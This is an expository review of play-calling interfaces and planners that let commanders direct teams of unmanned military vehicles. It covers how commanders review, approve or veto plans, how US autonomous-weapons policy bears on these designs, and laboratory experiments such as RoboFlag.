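IMPACT, a prototype control station from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, lets one operator direct a mix of air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. Its developers later tested it with a dozen simulated vehicles (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017, *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*). IMPACT divides the planning among several programs, whereas Playbook gave most of it to one component.

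*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of a play for watching a building from the air. An intelligent agent, here a program that allocates vehicles, recommends one based on estimated travel time, fuel use and other factors. A cooperative control algorithm then finds the best route to the building, taking account of no-fly zones. During the play, a monitoring program alerts the operator if the vehicle won't arrive on time.

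Fusion, the software that links these programs to the operator's screens, passes their messages through a shared hub. Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper (2015), in *Fusion*, explain that the programs use different message formats but appear to the operator as a single system. The operator sets a goal, and the planner returns a candidate plan. The operator can adjust the plan in a "sandbox", an area of the display where commands don't take effect immediately, while other screens show what the vehicles are doing. When the operator accepts the plan, Fusion sends it to the simulated vehicles.

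Developers can replace one of these programs without rebuilding the rest, but the operator may not be able to tell which program caused a problem. A late arrival might result from the agent's choice of vehicle, the route or a wrong estimate of speed, and each needs a different correction.

Dividing the work can also make the software miss the best plan. If a detour means A needs ten minutes to reach site 1 in the helicopter mission, the best plan takes 19 aircraft-minutes. Suppose the commander calls the three searches as separate plays, starting with site 1, and the software commits the fastest available aircraft to each. B goes to site 1 in seven minutes, A to site 2 in nine and C along the route in five, for a total of 21. A single play covering all three searches lets the planner consider them together.

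The Air Force Research Laboratory has released its route-planning software, UxAS (Unmanned Systems Autonomy Services), as open source. The accompanying guide, *Project for multi-UAV cooperative decision making*, describes about 30 services that exchange messages, including some that check mission requests, plan routes or coordinate vehicles. Working in sequence, the services can assign a list of tasks to a pool of vehicles and set the order in which each vehicle does its tasks. The guide calls the result "near-optimal" but doesn't specify what quantity the software optimises.

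UxAS plans how an aircraft views a road, a coast, a perimeter or any other line on a map in much the same way. The request specifies the line and the desired camera angle, and a line-search service calculates waypoints that give the camera that angle. When the aircraft reaches the first waypoint, the service starts updating the camera's aim point so that the view moves smoothly along the line. The operator therefore doesn't have to steer the aircraft or its camera.

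A planner that works may still be unsafe. *Practical Application of SPARK to OpenUxAS* reports that the existing software did not address safety or security. Its developers rewrote one core service in SPARK, a programming language with tools for proving that a program meets its specification, and reported positive first results. *Collaborative UAV Surveillance*, a thesis from Southern Illinois University Carbondale, adds that at the time of writing the software had very little physical flight time and no collision avoidance.

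Proofs could show that the software never approves a route through a listed no-fly zone, but not that the list is complete or that the operator asked for the right road. A correct plan is also not enough to prevent collisions, because two aircraft scheduled to cross the same point at different times may meet there if one runs late.

### One planner or many

A central planner compares options for the whole team and can find the best overall assignment. It needs up-to-date information from every aircraft and a working radio link to send out orders. In distributed planning, each aircraft does part of the calculation. In a simple version, the aircraft exchange bids for each task, and the lowest bidder takes it.

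In the helicopter mission, the aircraft would reach the best assignment without exchanging messages, because A's quickest search is site 1, B's is site 2 and C's is the route. But if B could search site 1 in three minutes, that site would be the quickest search for both A and B. Without a link between them, both would go there and site 2 would not be searched. A rule agreed before take-off, such as giving site 2 to B whenever the radio fails, would prevent this but make the plan somewhat less efficient.

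*Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016) proposes distributed planning for battles in which an enemy disrupts communications. In this concept, planning can happen aboard any aircraft, manned or unmanned. An aircraft can belong to several teams at once, with a different role in each, and if a team loses its leader, another aircraft can take over. A pilot who leads a team might be authorized to form smaller teams of unmanned aircraft for particular tasks, within limits set by the pilot's commander.

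This is a design concept without test results, but any test should examine the "double-bind" that Voshell and colleagues warn of, in which a person is responsible for the team's failures while the automation has the authority to act. Distributed planning makes this more likely, because the aircraft may change the plan when the commander can't see or stop the change. Voshell and colleagues argue that people must be able to see what the automation is doing and redirect it.

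In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), people guided a decentralised planner by changing its goals while a network of vehicles searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but it didn't significantly improve tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation. The 50% figure is the largest gain and doesn't show what was typical. The results still support leaving route calculations to the planner and letting people change its goals.

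Many designs combine the two approaches. A commander or central planner chooses the task, and the aircraft plans how to do it. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Open Autonomy Architecture Demonstrated for Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2022) describes a Boeing demonstration with the MQ-25, an unmanned aircraft for the US Navy. Another aircraft could give it a reconnaissance mission by specifying only the search area and the no-fly zones. The MQ-25's software checked the command against the aircraft's operating limits, planned the route and carried out the search pattern. The check is valuable because the aircraft has the best information about its own fuel and condition.

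*SCOUT*, from the software company Stottler Henke, describes a system that combines plays with a real-time scheduler. It is meant to let small groups of aircraft cooperate without communication, for example when the radio fails. A shared play should help because each aircraft can work out what the others are probably doing. The company's description doesn't include measurements of how well the system works.

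Aircraft can also choose some of their own goals. Unmanned Systems Technology's *U.S. Naval Research Laboratory Develops UAV Tactical Battle Manager* (2017) describes unmanned wingmen in simulated long-range air combat. An operator in the lead aircraft coordinates the team's goals, but each wingman observes its surroundings and can select its own mission objectives as the fight develops. This goes further than choosing a route to a target the commander named. If a wingman can replace "escort the lead" with "attack the nearest fighter", the commander can no longer tell from the approved plan what the aircraft will try to do. The commander would need to limit which objectives a wingman may adopt, as well as how it pursues them.

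### Replanning in flight

Suppose A's camera fails at minute 3, before the aircraft has finished searching site 1. The monitoring software reports the failure, and the planner looks for another aircraft. B will finish site 2 at minute 5 and needs six more minutes to reach and search site 1. C will finish the route at the same time but needs eight. B can finish at minute 11, just before the helicopter arrives, while C would finish at minute 13.

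The plan can be saved only because the alert came early. If the software detected the missing pictures only at minute 7, with B still circling over site 2, neither aircraft could meet the deadline. The planner would have to report this, and the commander could delay the helicopter or send it to site 2, which B has already searched.

Nagarajan and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich distinguish tactical from strategic replanning. A tactical response deals with the immediate problem, such as flying around bad weather, without first changing the mission's goals. A strategic response drops, adds or reorders goals, or abandons the mission. Giving site 1 to B is tactical because it keeps all three goals. Deciding that the helicopter can manage without site 1 is strategic because it drops a goal, and it leaves the helicopter's crew with nowhere else to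 land if site 2 becomes unusable.

Their survey, presented in May 2026, found much more work on routes than on goals. Unmanned aircraft usually respond to engine trouble, low fuel or a lost radio link with a procedure that engineers chose in advance, such as flying home. One design for automated mission management leaves changes to the flight plan and objectives to the pilot in command. Another team showed that an onboard computer could weigh several criteria when planning a route, but only to a single destination. The survey covers single aircraft, mainly for cargo, and found that research on distributing tasks had focused on fleets.

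The German researchers want aircraft to make more strategic decisions because a remote operator may have a poor link, outdated information or too little time to compare alternatives. In one of their examples, a cargo aircraft has to cross a motorway where rescue helicopters have arrived after an accident. It could wait, go around, land at an alternate airport or return home, and the best choice depends on its fuel, the weather and how urgently someone needs the cargo.

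The same argument is weaker for a mission commander who is nearby and has a good link. A commander who has called "Search Ahead" has reason to want a say before an aircraft drops a landing site from its goals, because the change affects people who are about to land. The play could specify in advance that the aircraft may reroute freely but needs approval to drop a goal, and what it should do if the commander can't be reached.

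Before take-off, planners can also prepare for losses. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, plan routes for a fleet in areas where the level of threat varies. They distinguish robustness, the ability to withstand disruption, from resilience, the ability to recover from it. Their methods adapt the mission as it proceeds and let the aircraft's waypoints overlap, which can raise the probability that the fleet covers the whole area.

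Overlapping searches make the team more likely to cover every place. Suppose each of three aircraft has a 10% chance of being shot down before it searches anything, independently of the others. If each searches a different place, the team covers all three only when every aircraft survives, which happens about 73% of the time. If each searches two places, so that two different aircraft visit every place, the team can lose any one aircraft and still cover everything, which raises the chance of success to about 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because the extra searches take longer, use more fuel and expose the aircraft to more danger. A planner that minimises only total time would never choose this plan.

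### From a sentence to a play

A pilot whose hands are busy may find speaking easier than using a menu. By 2015, Rowe and colleagues had connected speech interpreters to Fusion. A large language model could accept much looser wording than a fixed list of spoken commands. The pilot might say, "Have a look up the road and at both landing sites before the transport gets in." The model would select "Search Ahead", match "the road" to a route on the map, identify the two sites and take the deadline from the helicopter's schedule. The planner would then choose the aircraft and compute the routes as before.

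With this arrangement, designers can restrict the model's output to plays and settings that exist in the task model. The planner can reject a call that names an unknown play, leaves out a landing site or sets an impossible deadline, but it can't detect a valid call that differs from what the pilot meant. If two roads lead to the landing sites and the model picks the wrong one, the planner will produce a feasible search of that road.

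A useful test would therefore count valid calls and correct calls separately. Suppose a model turns 98 of 100 spoken orders into valid calls, but only 95 of those match what the speaker meant. The planner will reject the two invalid calls, but the three that are valid and wrong will reach the commander as recommended plans. Small error rates also add up within a call. If a call has five settings and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole call is right about 95% of the time.

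A language model could also propose the assignment and routes itself, and conventional software could check them. Checking whether three searches meet a deadline takes three comparisons, but showing that no better assignment exists requires searching through the alternatives. A checker that only compares times with the deadline could block an infeasible plan but let a needlessly slow one through. In either arrangement, the software can mark its interpretation of the order on the map before it starts planning, so that the pilot can see which road it has chosen and catch a misunderstanding.

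## Interface studies: how the commander reviews, changes and approves a plan

The planner makes most of the decisions in a recommended plan before the commander sees it. In the helicopter mission, it chooses which unmanned aircraft will search the route and each landing site, and how each aircraft will get there. The commander sees these choices on the review screen and can still change them easily before any aircraft moves.

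### Five responses to a recommended plan

The commander can accept the plan, choose an alternative, request a new plan with an added constraint, edit a route by hand, or reject the plan. Accepting takes a single press. Rejecting is just as quick, but it leaves the team without a plan and gives the planner no reason, so the next call may return the same plan.

Suppose the planner recommends sending C along the route, A to site 1 and B to site 2. The commander knows, but the planner's data doesn't show, that C has the loudest engine and that the route passes a village where people might report it. The commander could look through the alternatives and pick the plan that sends A along the route and C to site 1, or bar C from the route and let the planner work out the rest. Both lead to the same plan, but only the constraint stays in force if the plan has to change. If the commander had just picked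 a plan from the list and A later had to turn back, the planner could send C along the route after all.

Editing a route by hand can cause a similar problem. Suppose the commander accepts A for the route but drags its path around the village, which adds four minutes. The plan now takes 23 aircraft-minutes instead of 19. The planner would then rate a different plan slightly better, at 22, with B flying the route, A going to site 1 and C to site 2. But B's path still passes the village, which is what the commander had just tried to prevent. Marking the village as a no-fly zone avoids this. If the detour also adds four minutes to B's path, the plan with A remains the best.

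Drawing a line is still the quickest way to change a plan when the reason is hard to express as a rule, for example when a pilot wants an aircraft to keep to one side of a ridge. The planner should then prompt the user to choose whether the edit applies to one aircraft or all of them.

A commander can also accept a plan with conditions. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes a hypothetical attack on air defences in which an F-35A pilot leads several Ghost Bats, which are unmanned combat aircraft. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat recommends a different formation and different sensor tasks. The pilot checks the recommendation against the mission's priorities, adds constraints and authorises the Ghost Bats to make small manoeuvres without further approval, but keeps the decisions about lethal force and the order of the attack. The scenario does not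 specify how the pilot would enter those constraints during an attack.

### What the screen should show when the plan changes

Barring C from the route changes the jobs of two aircraft. A, the next quickest along the route, takes it over and needs six minutes. C takes over site 1 and needs eight minutes, where A would have needed four. The best total rises from 14 to 19 aircraft-minutes, and the last search ends at minute 8 instead of minute 5. If the commander also requires every search to end by minute 7, no plan meets both requirements.

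| Commander's instructions | Best plan | What a good screen would show |
|---|---|---|
| Search all three places before the helicopter arrives at minute 12 | C on the route, A at site 1, B at site 2; 14 aircraft-minutes; ends at minute 5 | The three routes on a map, each finish time, and seven minutes to spare |
| The same, but C may not search the route | A on the route, C at site 1, B at site 2; 19 aircraft-minutes; ends at minute 8 | The ban on C, the new jobs of A and C, the extra five aircraft-minutes and the three-minute delay |
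| The same ban, and every search must end by minute 7 | None | A clear statement that no plan exists, the two instructions that conflict, and the changes that would make a plan possible |

In the second case, a screen that showed only the new plan would hide the three minutes the ban added. The commander might or might not accept the extra time to keep C away from the village, but can't judge without seeing both figures.

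The case with no plan needs the most explanation, because each instruction can be met on its own. C can stay off the route if the searches may run to minute 8, and the searches can all end by minute 7 if C may fly the route. If the software reported only "no plan found", the commander would have to guess which instruction to give up. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, by Marius Dudek and Axel Schulte of the Bundeswehr University Munich, proposes that the software check each task as soon as the pilot creates it and offer alternatives if the task isn't feasible.

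Here the screen could offer three kinds of change. Moving the deadline to minute 8 allows the plan with A on the route. Lifting the ban on C restores the original plan. Keeping both instructions means dropping a search. Without site 1, A and B can finish the other two by minute 6. The planner can calculate all three options, but it shouldn't pick one and present it as the plan, because each breaks an instruction the commander gave.

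### Consent and veto

A commander can approve a plan by consent, where nothing happens until the commander agrees, or by veto, where the plan goes ahead unless the commander stops it within a set time. These are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. An attentive commander with plenty of time would get much the same result from either, but a busy one might not respond, in which case the plan would wait under consent and go ahead under veto.

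When a plan needs the commander's consent, the team can't start it until the commander responds. The plan that keeps C off the route takes eight minutes and the helicopter arrives at minute 12, so the commander has four minutes to agree. If the helicopter crew needs three minutes to study the pictures, the commander has only one. A commander who spent two minutes evading a missile would return to a plan that could no longer finish in time. The screen should therefore show how long the commander has to approve the plan, and the planner should replace the plan when that time runs out.

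A veto keeps the team moving, but it requires the commander to notice the plan, understand it and find the fault before the timer runs out. With a 30-second window, the same pilot would come back to find the aircraft a minute and a half into a plan nobody had read. This may not matter much for a search, since the aircraft can turn round, but if C has already flown past the village, the commander can't undo that.

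The choice between requiring consent and allowing a veto matters more when the radio link fails. If the commander must consent, an aircraft that receives no reply does not start the plan. If the plan goes ahead unless the commander vetoes it, silence could mean that the commander agrees or that the plan never arrived. A safer design would start the veto timer only after the commander's display had confirmed that it received the plan.

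Designers can choose between consent and veto for each kind of decision. When A's camera failed at minute 3 in the earlier example, B could still search site 1 before the helicopter arrived if it left site 2 by minute 6. That gave the commander three minutes to consent. A veto would suit this change fairly well, because the new plan keeps all three goals and B can turn back. Dropping a landing site should require consent even when time is short, because the helicopter's crew may later need that site.

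### IMPACT's icons, plan comparisons and status displays

The operator of IMPACT, the Air Force Research Laboratory's prototype control station, calls plays with pictorial icons that combine several pieces of information in a small space. Other displays let the operator compare courses of action and see how each play is going. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) tests this design against questions compiled by specialists in military airlift planning. The specialists drew the questions from their own work and thought they might help designers elsewhere.

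The questions fall into three groups. The first, on "situation drivers", covers the circumstances that determine how a person and the software should share the work. Calhoun and colleagues matched this group to IMPACT's range of control, which runs from manual to fully autonomous and can differ between vehicles and tasks. They matched the second group, on visualisations and control mechanisms, to the icons, and the third, on how the automation generates and presents solutions, to the plan comparisons and status displays.

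Airlift planners and vehicle operators face a similar problem because both must decide whether to trust a schedule made by software. But the laboratory's researchers applied the questions only after they had built the station. They judged that the questions would probably have led to the same icons, which is weaker evidence than giving the questions to a new design team and testing what it built. They also wanted more research on two-way communication and on how an operator can redirect the automation during complex missions.

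The station's Task Manager, a display that tracks jobs and the plays that serve them, has had a more direct test. Each job appeared as an icon in a row that showed its priority. The icon's outline showed whether the operator, a teammate or both had to do the job. Clicking the icon opened a window with the message that had prompted the job, its age, its subtasks and which of them were complete.

Frost and colleagues report ratings from 24 participants, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, participants gave the display's overall look and feel an average of 4.38, the clarity of the steps they had to take 4.42 and the icons 4.04. But they said that important details, especially whether a job was complete, were too hard to find. They wanted clearer links between jobs and plays, and a quicker way to see who was doing what.

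The redesign puts a bar under each icon, with a section for each subtask that fills in when the subtask is complete. A job and the plays called for it share a colour, and separate columns replace the coded circles. Frost and colleagues had not yet compared the two versions when they wrote. The first version's high ratings are a reason to be cautious about the second, since people can like a display that makes them search for the information they need.

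### Two studies of a future fighter cockpit

IMPACT's operator sits at a control station, but a fighter pilot has to review plans while flying. In February 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published two papers on this problem, both about the same mock-up. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) explains the design. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes how the team developed it and what pilots thought of it.

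The team began with interviews and workshops with German Air Force pilots and sat in on mission management courses. With the pilots' help, it then built an abstraction hierarchy, a method from the engineer Jens Rasmussen that describes a system from its overall purpose down to its physical parts. Theirs has five levels:

1. the expected success of the mission
2. compliance with the mission's objectives, and risk
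3. tasking, timing and use of resources under objectives; under risk, the danger to the pilot's own aircraft, the unmanned aircraft and other friendly forces, and the chance of a mishap
4. physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance
5. physical parts, such as engines and hydraulics

The top three levels stay on the screen, the first two as bars with percentages and the third as icons. Grey means no problem, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one. The pilot opens the lower levels only when needed. Ernst and colleagues compare a simple version of the idea to a phone's route planner, which lists a few routes with the time and distance of each. A strike plan, however, has too many properties to show in a single list like that.

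The example is an attack on an airfield with eight unmanned aircraft. A surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway, the current plan's expected success drops and two icons turn red. The planner then displays Plan A and Plan B beside the current plan, with the same bars and icons for each. The map shows in blue and brown which aircraft would attack which target, and a schedule shows when. The comparison is most useful when the planner can't identify a single best answer, such as when one plan has higher expected success against the targets and the other is more likely to bring the aircraft home.

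The mock-up shows the choice a pilot would face, but neither paper reports which plans pilots chose, how long they took to choose or whether they chose well.

Pilots could also misread the percentages. In one illustration, a plan has 60% compliance with its objectives, 80% risk and 40% expected success. Ernst and colleagues describe expected success as the sum of the other two figures, and the numbers fit an equal average of the compliance (60) and 100 minus the risk (20). If that is the rule, a plan with 30% compliance and 50% risk would also score 40%, despite having half the compliance and much lower risk. A pilot might also take "40% success" to be the probability that the mission works, which such an average doesn't measure. Pilots therefore need the second-level bars, which show compliance and risk separately, to compare plans.

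An all-grey screen means only that nothing the designers chose to measure has gone wrong. In the valley reconnaissance, the pilot wanted the aircraft to stay hidden, but the play had no setting for that, so every icon could be grey while the aircraft flew low past the enemy.

German Air Force pilots (number not given) evaluated the interface in a workshop. They liked the layout and understood the bars and icons, but found the breakdown of risk too detailed. Much of their feedback was about the map, where they wanted more information, optional layers and a choice of map types. They disliked the text-based task schedule and asked for a more schematic one based on the map.

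The pilots' views on changing plans are the most relevant to play calling. According to Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, they wanted to enter new constraints efficiently, such as a no-fly zone or a rule that half the unmanned aircraft must always stay within a certain distance of the pilot. They also wanted the unmanned aircraft to fly as independently as possible, to keep their own workload down. They preferred to adjust plans near the top of the hierarchy, for example by changing the acceptable risk or putting tasking ahead of timing. A similar control would also help in the helicopter mission, where the planner otherwise chooses between saving aircraft time and finishing sooner without the commander's input.

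The pilots accepted that such changes must stay within the intent of the commander above them. The researchers envisage a system in which each person in the chain of command has a local planner, and a new plan at one level can create tasks, constraints or requests for the other levels. A fighter pilot's approval may therefore change what another commander has to approve.

### What a mock-up can't settle

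Workshops help designers find out what a map lacks or which icons pilots misread while the design is still a drawing, which is much cheaper to change than a cockpit. They provide little evidence about performance, because the pilots have time to study the screen, are not flying an aircraft and are not under fire. The designers also supply the plans, so a workshop can't test whether pilots would notice a plausible but wrong plan unless the designers deliberately include an error.

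Fighter pilots know air combat, but none has spent years leading a team of eight unmanned aircraft, so their preferences are partly predictions about a job that doesn't exist yet. They asked for highly independent aircraft and less workload, but people may be poor at predicting whether they would still understand the mission when the automation failed.

Some evidence for the display comes from earlier simulations in which airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal system states using the same style of colour-coded icon. But finding the one faulty system is easier to score, and probably easier to do, than choosing between two acceptable strike plans. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan a more formal evaluation in a high-fidelity flight simulator. They also acknowledge that future systems may not have the planner characteristics they assumed.

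### Does approval keep the commander in control?

Approving a plan may not give the commander control over every detail that the software filled in, though advocates of play calling often suggest that it does. In the helicopter mission, a commander who accepts the plan with C at site 1 has clearly decided that C will search there, but may not have decided that C will approach from the north at 200 metres if that detail was two clicks down and the helicopter was already on its way.

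Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the claim with a different one. They start from Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower than command and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Officers routinely command people whose actions they don't control in detail. Under "mission command", the officer states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest.

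The usual standard for autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control", which one paper defines as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene. The paper argues that this standard is poorly suited to war because it needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. It proposes instead that a person keep command while the machine exercises control within tested limits.

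In a fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander assigns an unmanned ground vehicle to carry the soldier to hospital, and the vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it hasn't got through and takes the detour at once. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

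Hepworth and colleagues treat this as mission command working as it should. The commander's limits did shape the vehicle's actions, and waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle was already partway round when the approval came, so the approval had no effect on its choice. If the commander had known of an ambush on the detour, the answer would have come too late. The commander remained responsible for a decision that the machine made. An order that also covered the loss of the radio link would have given the commander more say, because a person would have chosen in advance between waiting and going on.

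The story also ends well because its authors chose that ending. They compare their conclusions with an earlier assessment of whether six principles of mission command can apply to machines. Based on the story, they upgrade four of the principles, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, from partly applicable to applicable. They acknowledge that research has measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined what it would mean for the machine. They also concede that mutual trust doesn't apply, because the machine can't trust the commander.

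They answer the worry about responsibility by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous system, so somebody is always accountable. A court could use that chain to identify who is accountable, but it doesn't give the commander the means to prevent a mistake. Voshell and colleagues described this problem as a "double-bind" between responsibility and the authority to act.

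Dudek and Schulte keep the goal of control but make it depend on much more than approval. In their scheme, a task has an action, a target, criteria for success and constraints. The pilot must always specify the action and target. Constraints are optional, because they either narrow the ways of doing the task or set values that the software could choose for itself. What the pilot leaves out, the software has to explain:

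- Before the task starts, it describes the chain of actions it intends to take.
- During the task, it shows what each aircraft is doing and can add why, and it warns the pilot when its prediction of success changes.
- For broad tasks, it may ask the pilot to choose between actions, which could also keep the pilot alert.
- Afterwards, it reports success or failure and can show what resources the task used.

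In the valley, a description such as "two aircraft, low along the valley floor" would have shown the pilot at once that the plan didn't keep the aircraft hidden, even though no constraint had failed. The scheme also rules out software whose decisions nobody can explain, because it couldn't produce the description. Dudek and Schulte built their aircraft behaviour from behaviour trees, which lay out possible actions and the conditions for each in a branching structure, and added a component that generates feedback. They hadn't yet tested how the different kinds of feedback affect performance or situation awareness. Each extra message also takes some of the attention that the play was supposed to save the pilot.

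### What US policy asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the main US rules on the subject. It requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. It doesn't require a person to approve every plan, let alone every detail of one. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would cover the three aircraft searching ahead of the helicopter only if they were armed.

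For armed systems, the provisions that affect the review screen require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that makes clear which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within limits, including time and area, that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing.

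This last rule is stricter than the one the ground vehicle followed. A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier may reasonably drive on when it meets a blocked track and can't reach its commander, but an armed aircraft whose attack has run outside its limits may not treat the lack of a reply as permission. The same play can therefore need two rules for a lost link, one for movement and one for weapons.

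The choice between consent and veto may also matter legally. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A play that lets software pick targets and attack them unless the pilot objects appears to meet that definition, but one that waits for the pilot to approve each target doesn't. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Weapons supervised by an operator are exempt if they are used for defence, such as intercepting attacks on a base or a crewed aircraft, and target only equipment. An offensive play that goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes it would probably need both rounds of approval.

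Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the 2023 text repeated the 2012 version's phrase about appropriate human judgment without clearing up its ambiguities. In play calling, a commander could approve a strike plan after studying it for five minutes or glancing at it for two seconds, and the phrase doesn't specify whether two seconds is enough. Allied forces use different wording. According to the Australian Army's website The Cove, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to judgment and care and add that clear human responsibility shall apply. None of these phrases specifies a minimum review time or which details a person must see.

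An article on the defence website War on the Rocks replies to critics who want a human "in the loop". It argues that the phrase implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have, and that the judgment that matters is an accountable person's decision to authorise force, before launch. This is persuasive for a missile that flies for a few minutes towards a target somebody chose. It fits a play less well, because a play may last much longer and the planner may replace the plan several times while it runs. The commander judged the first plan, and that judgment is worth less after each change that nobody reviews.

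CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also objects that officials apply the directive's definition to the drone or missile, although the software that assigns tasks and targets to the whole force may be what selects the targets. It proposes that the definition cover any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A planner for strike plays could then itself count as a weapon system if no person approved its targets. That would require testing and review of the component that fills in a play's details, but the definition could also cover much ordinary planning software, and the boundary would be hard to draw.

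The directive's wording may soon change or may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Before that order, the text had changed only occasionally since 2012, most recently in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

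By that definition, controlling a play takes more than pressing "accept". If C is heading for site 1 and a patrol moves in beneath its path at minute 4, the commander has to be able to see where C is going, learn of the danger in time and turn the aircraft round. The commander doesn't need to have read the route beforehand to control it in this way. If the link is lost, even a commander who read every waypoint controls only what C was ordered to do in that event.

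## Laboratory experiments comparing plays with direct control

A commander who turns aircraft C around in the middle of a search is steering it directly instead of relying on the play. To keep control of the team, the commander needs both ways of giving orders and must be able to switch between them. Researchers have compared the two in laboratory experiments with volunteers and simulated vehicles, beginning with a game.

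### Capture the flag with robots

RoboFlag is a computer version of capture the flag. The participant directs a team of robots and tries to take the flag of an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments using RoboFlag. Participants supervised up to eight robots by calling plays, using waypoint control or doing both.

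These plays were simpler than the ones the Playbook planner works with. Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* lists three: circling in defence, circling in attack and patrolling the border. They were ready-made behaviours, and participants had no recommended plan to review. The game can therefore test whether calling a play is a good way to give an order, but not whether people can judge a plan.

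In the first experiment, participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, but they also reported slightly higher workload, possibly because each order required them to decide how to direct a robot as well as what it should do.

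The third experiment varied what sort of order the participant could give and how many robots one order could cover. Besides waypoints and plays, the orders included "super-plays", which combined several plays into one order for a group, such as all-out offence or a mixture of offence and defence. The researchers tested eight of the possible interfaces, with four robots and with eight.

| Orders available | One robot at a time | All robots at once | Any number the participant chose |
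|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Plays only | Tested | | Tested |
| Super-plays only | | Tested | Tested |
| All three | | | Tested |

The interfaces in the last column count as flexible and the rest as restricted. Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

This result is only partly about plays, because one of the flexible interfaces offered only waypoints, which the participant could send to any number of robots. The workload ratings give a clearer comparison of plays and waypoints. Participants found the three waypoint-only interfaces more demanding than the four that offered only plays or only super-plays. They also reported higher workload with eight robots than with four.

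### Why the advantage disappeared with eight robots

The researchers suspected that a fully flexible interface took too much effort to manage with eight robots. Furukawa, who took part in the experiment, examined this with a computer model of the operator. The model breaks the operator's work into small steps of recognising the situation, deciding and acting. Each step takes a random length of time and makes demands on sight, hearing, thought, movement or speech. Furukawa simulated one minute of play 1,000 times for each interface and team size, 16,000 runs in all, and added up the demands.

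Simulated workload was higher with eight robots, and generally higher with waypoints alone than with plays. It was also high with the interface that offered all three kinds of order, especially with eight robots. Participants' own ratings had followed much the same pattern.

However, Furukawa had built much of this pattern into the model. The model assumed that an operator with eight robots was about twice as likely to have to step in by hand as one with four, and twice as likely with waypoints as with plays. It also assumed that decisions took longer when there were more options, so it was almost bound to show more work with more robots and more options.

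The first version also gave much lower workloads than participants had reported for the two interfaces that commanded every robot at once. Furukawa raised the assumed need to step in for those two and reran the model, which brought the figures closer. So the model shows that the effort of managing the interface could explain the lost advantage. A direct test would keep all eight robots but make the choices easier, perhaps through more practice, to check whether the advantage came back.

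The example strike used by the German cockpit researchers also has eight unmanned aircraft. A pilot who calls one play for all eight has fewer orders to give than a RoboFlag player who keeps redirecting individual robots. That advantage would mostly disappear if the pilot started correcting the aircraft one by one.

### Slower missions with plays alone

Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006), in *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, compared five interfaces in another RoboFlag experiment. Twelve participants each completed 75 trials with four to eight robots. Missions took longer with plays alone than with waypoint control alone. Results improved when participants could choose freely between the two, but the improvement was only marginally significant, just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

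This is the clearest result against plays in the RoboFlag studies. If the plays resembled the ones Furukawa lists, a likely reason is that a circling or patrolling robot keeps to its pattern when a gap opens in the defence, unless the play's designers provided for that. A player with waypoint control who sees the gap can send a robot straight through it.

Participants in the 2005 experiment found plays less demanding than waypoints, so plays might still suit a pilot who has an aircraft to fly, even if the mission takes longer. Saving attention matters little in a game where the robots are the player's only job. Mission time alone may therefore understate the value of plays in a cockpit.

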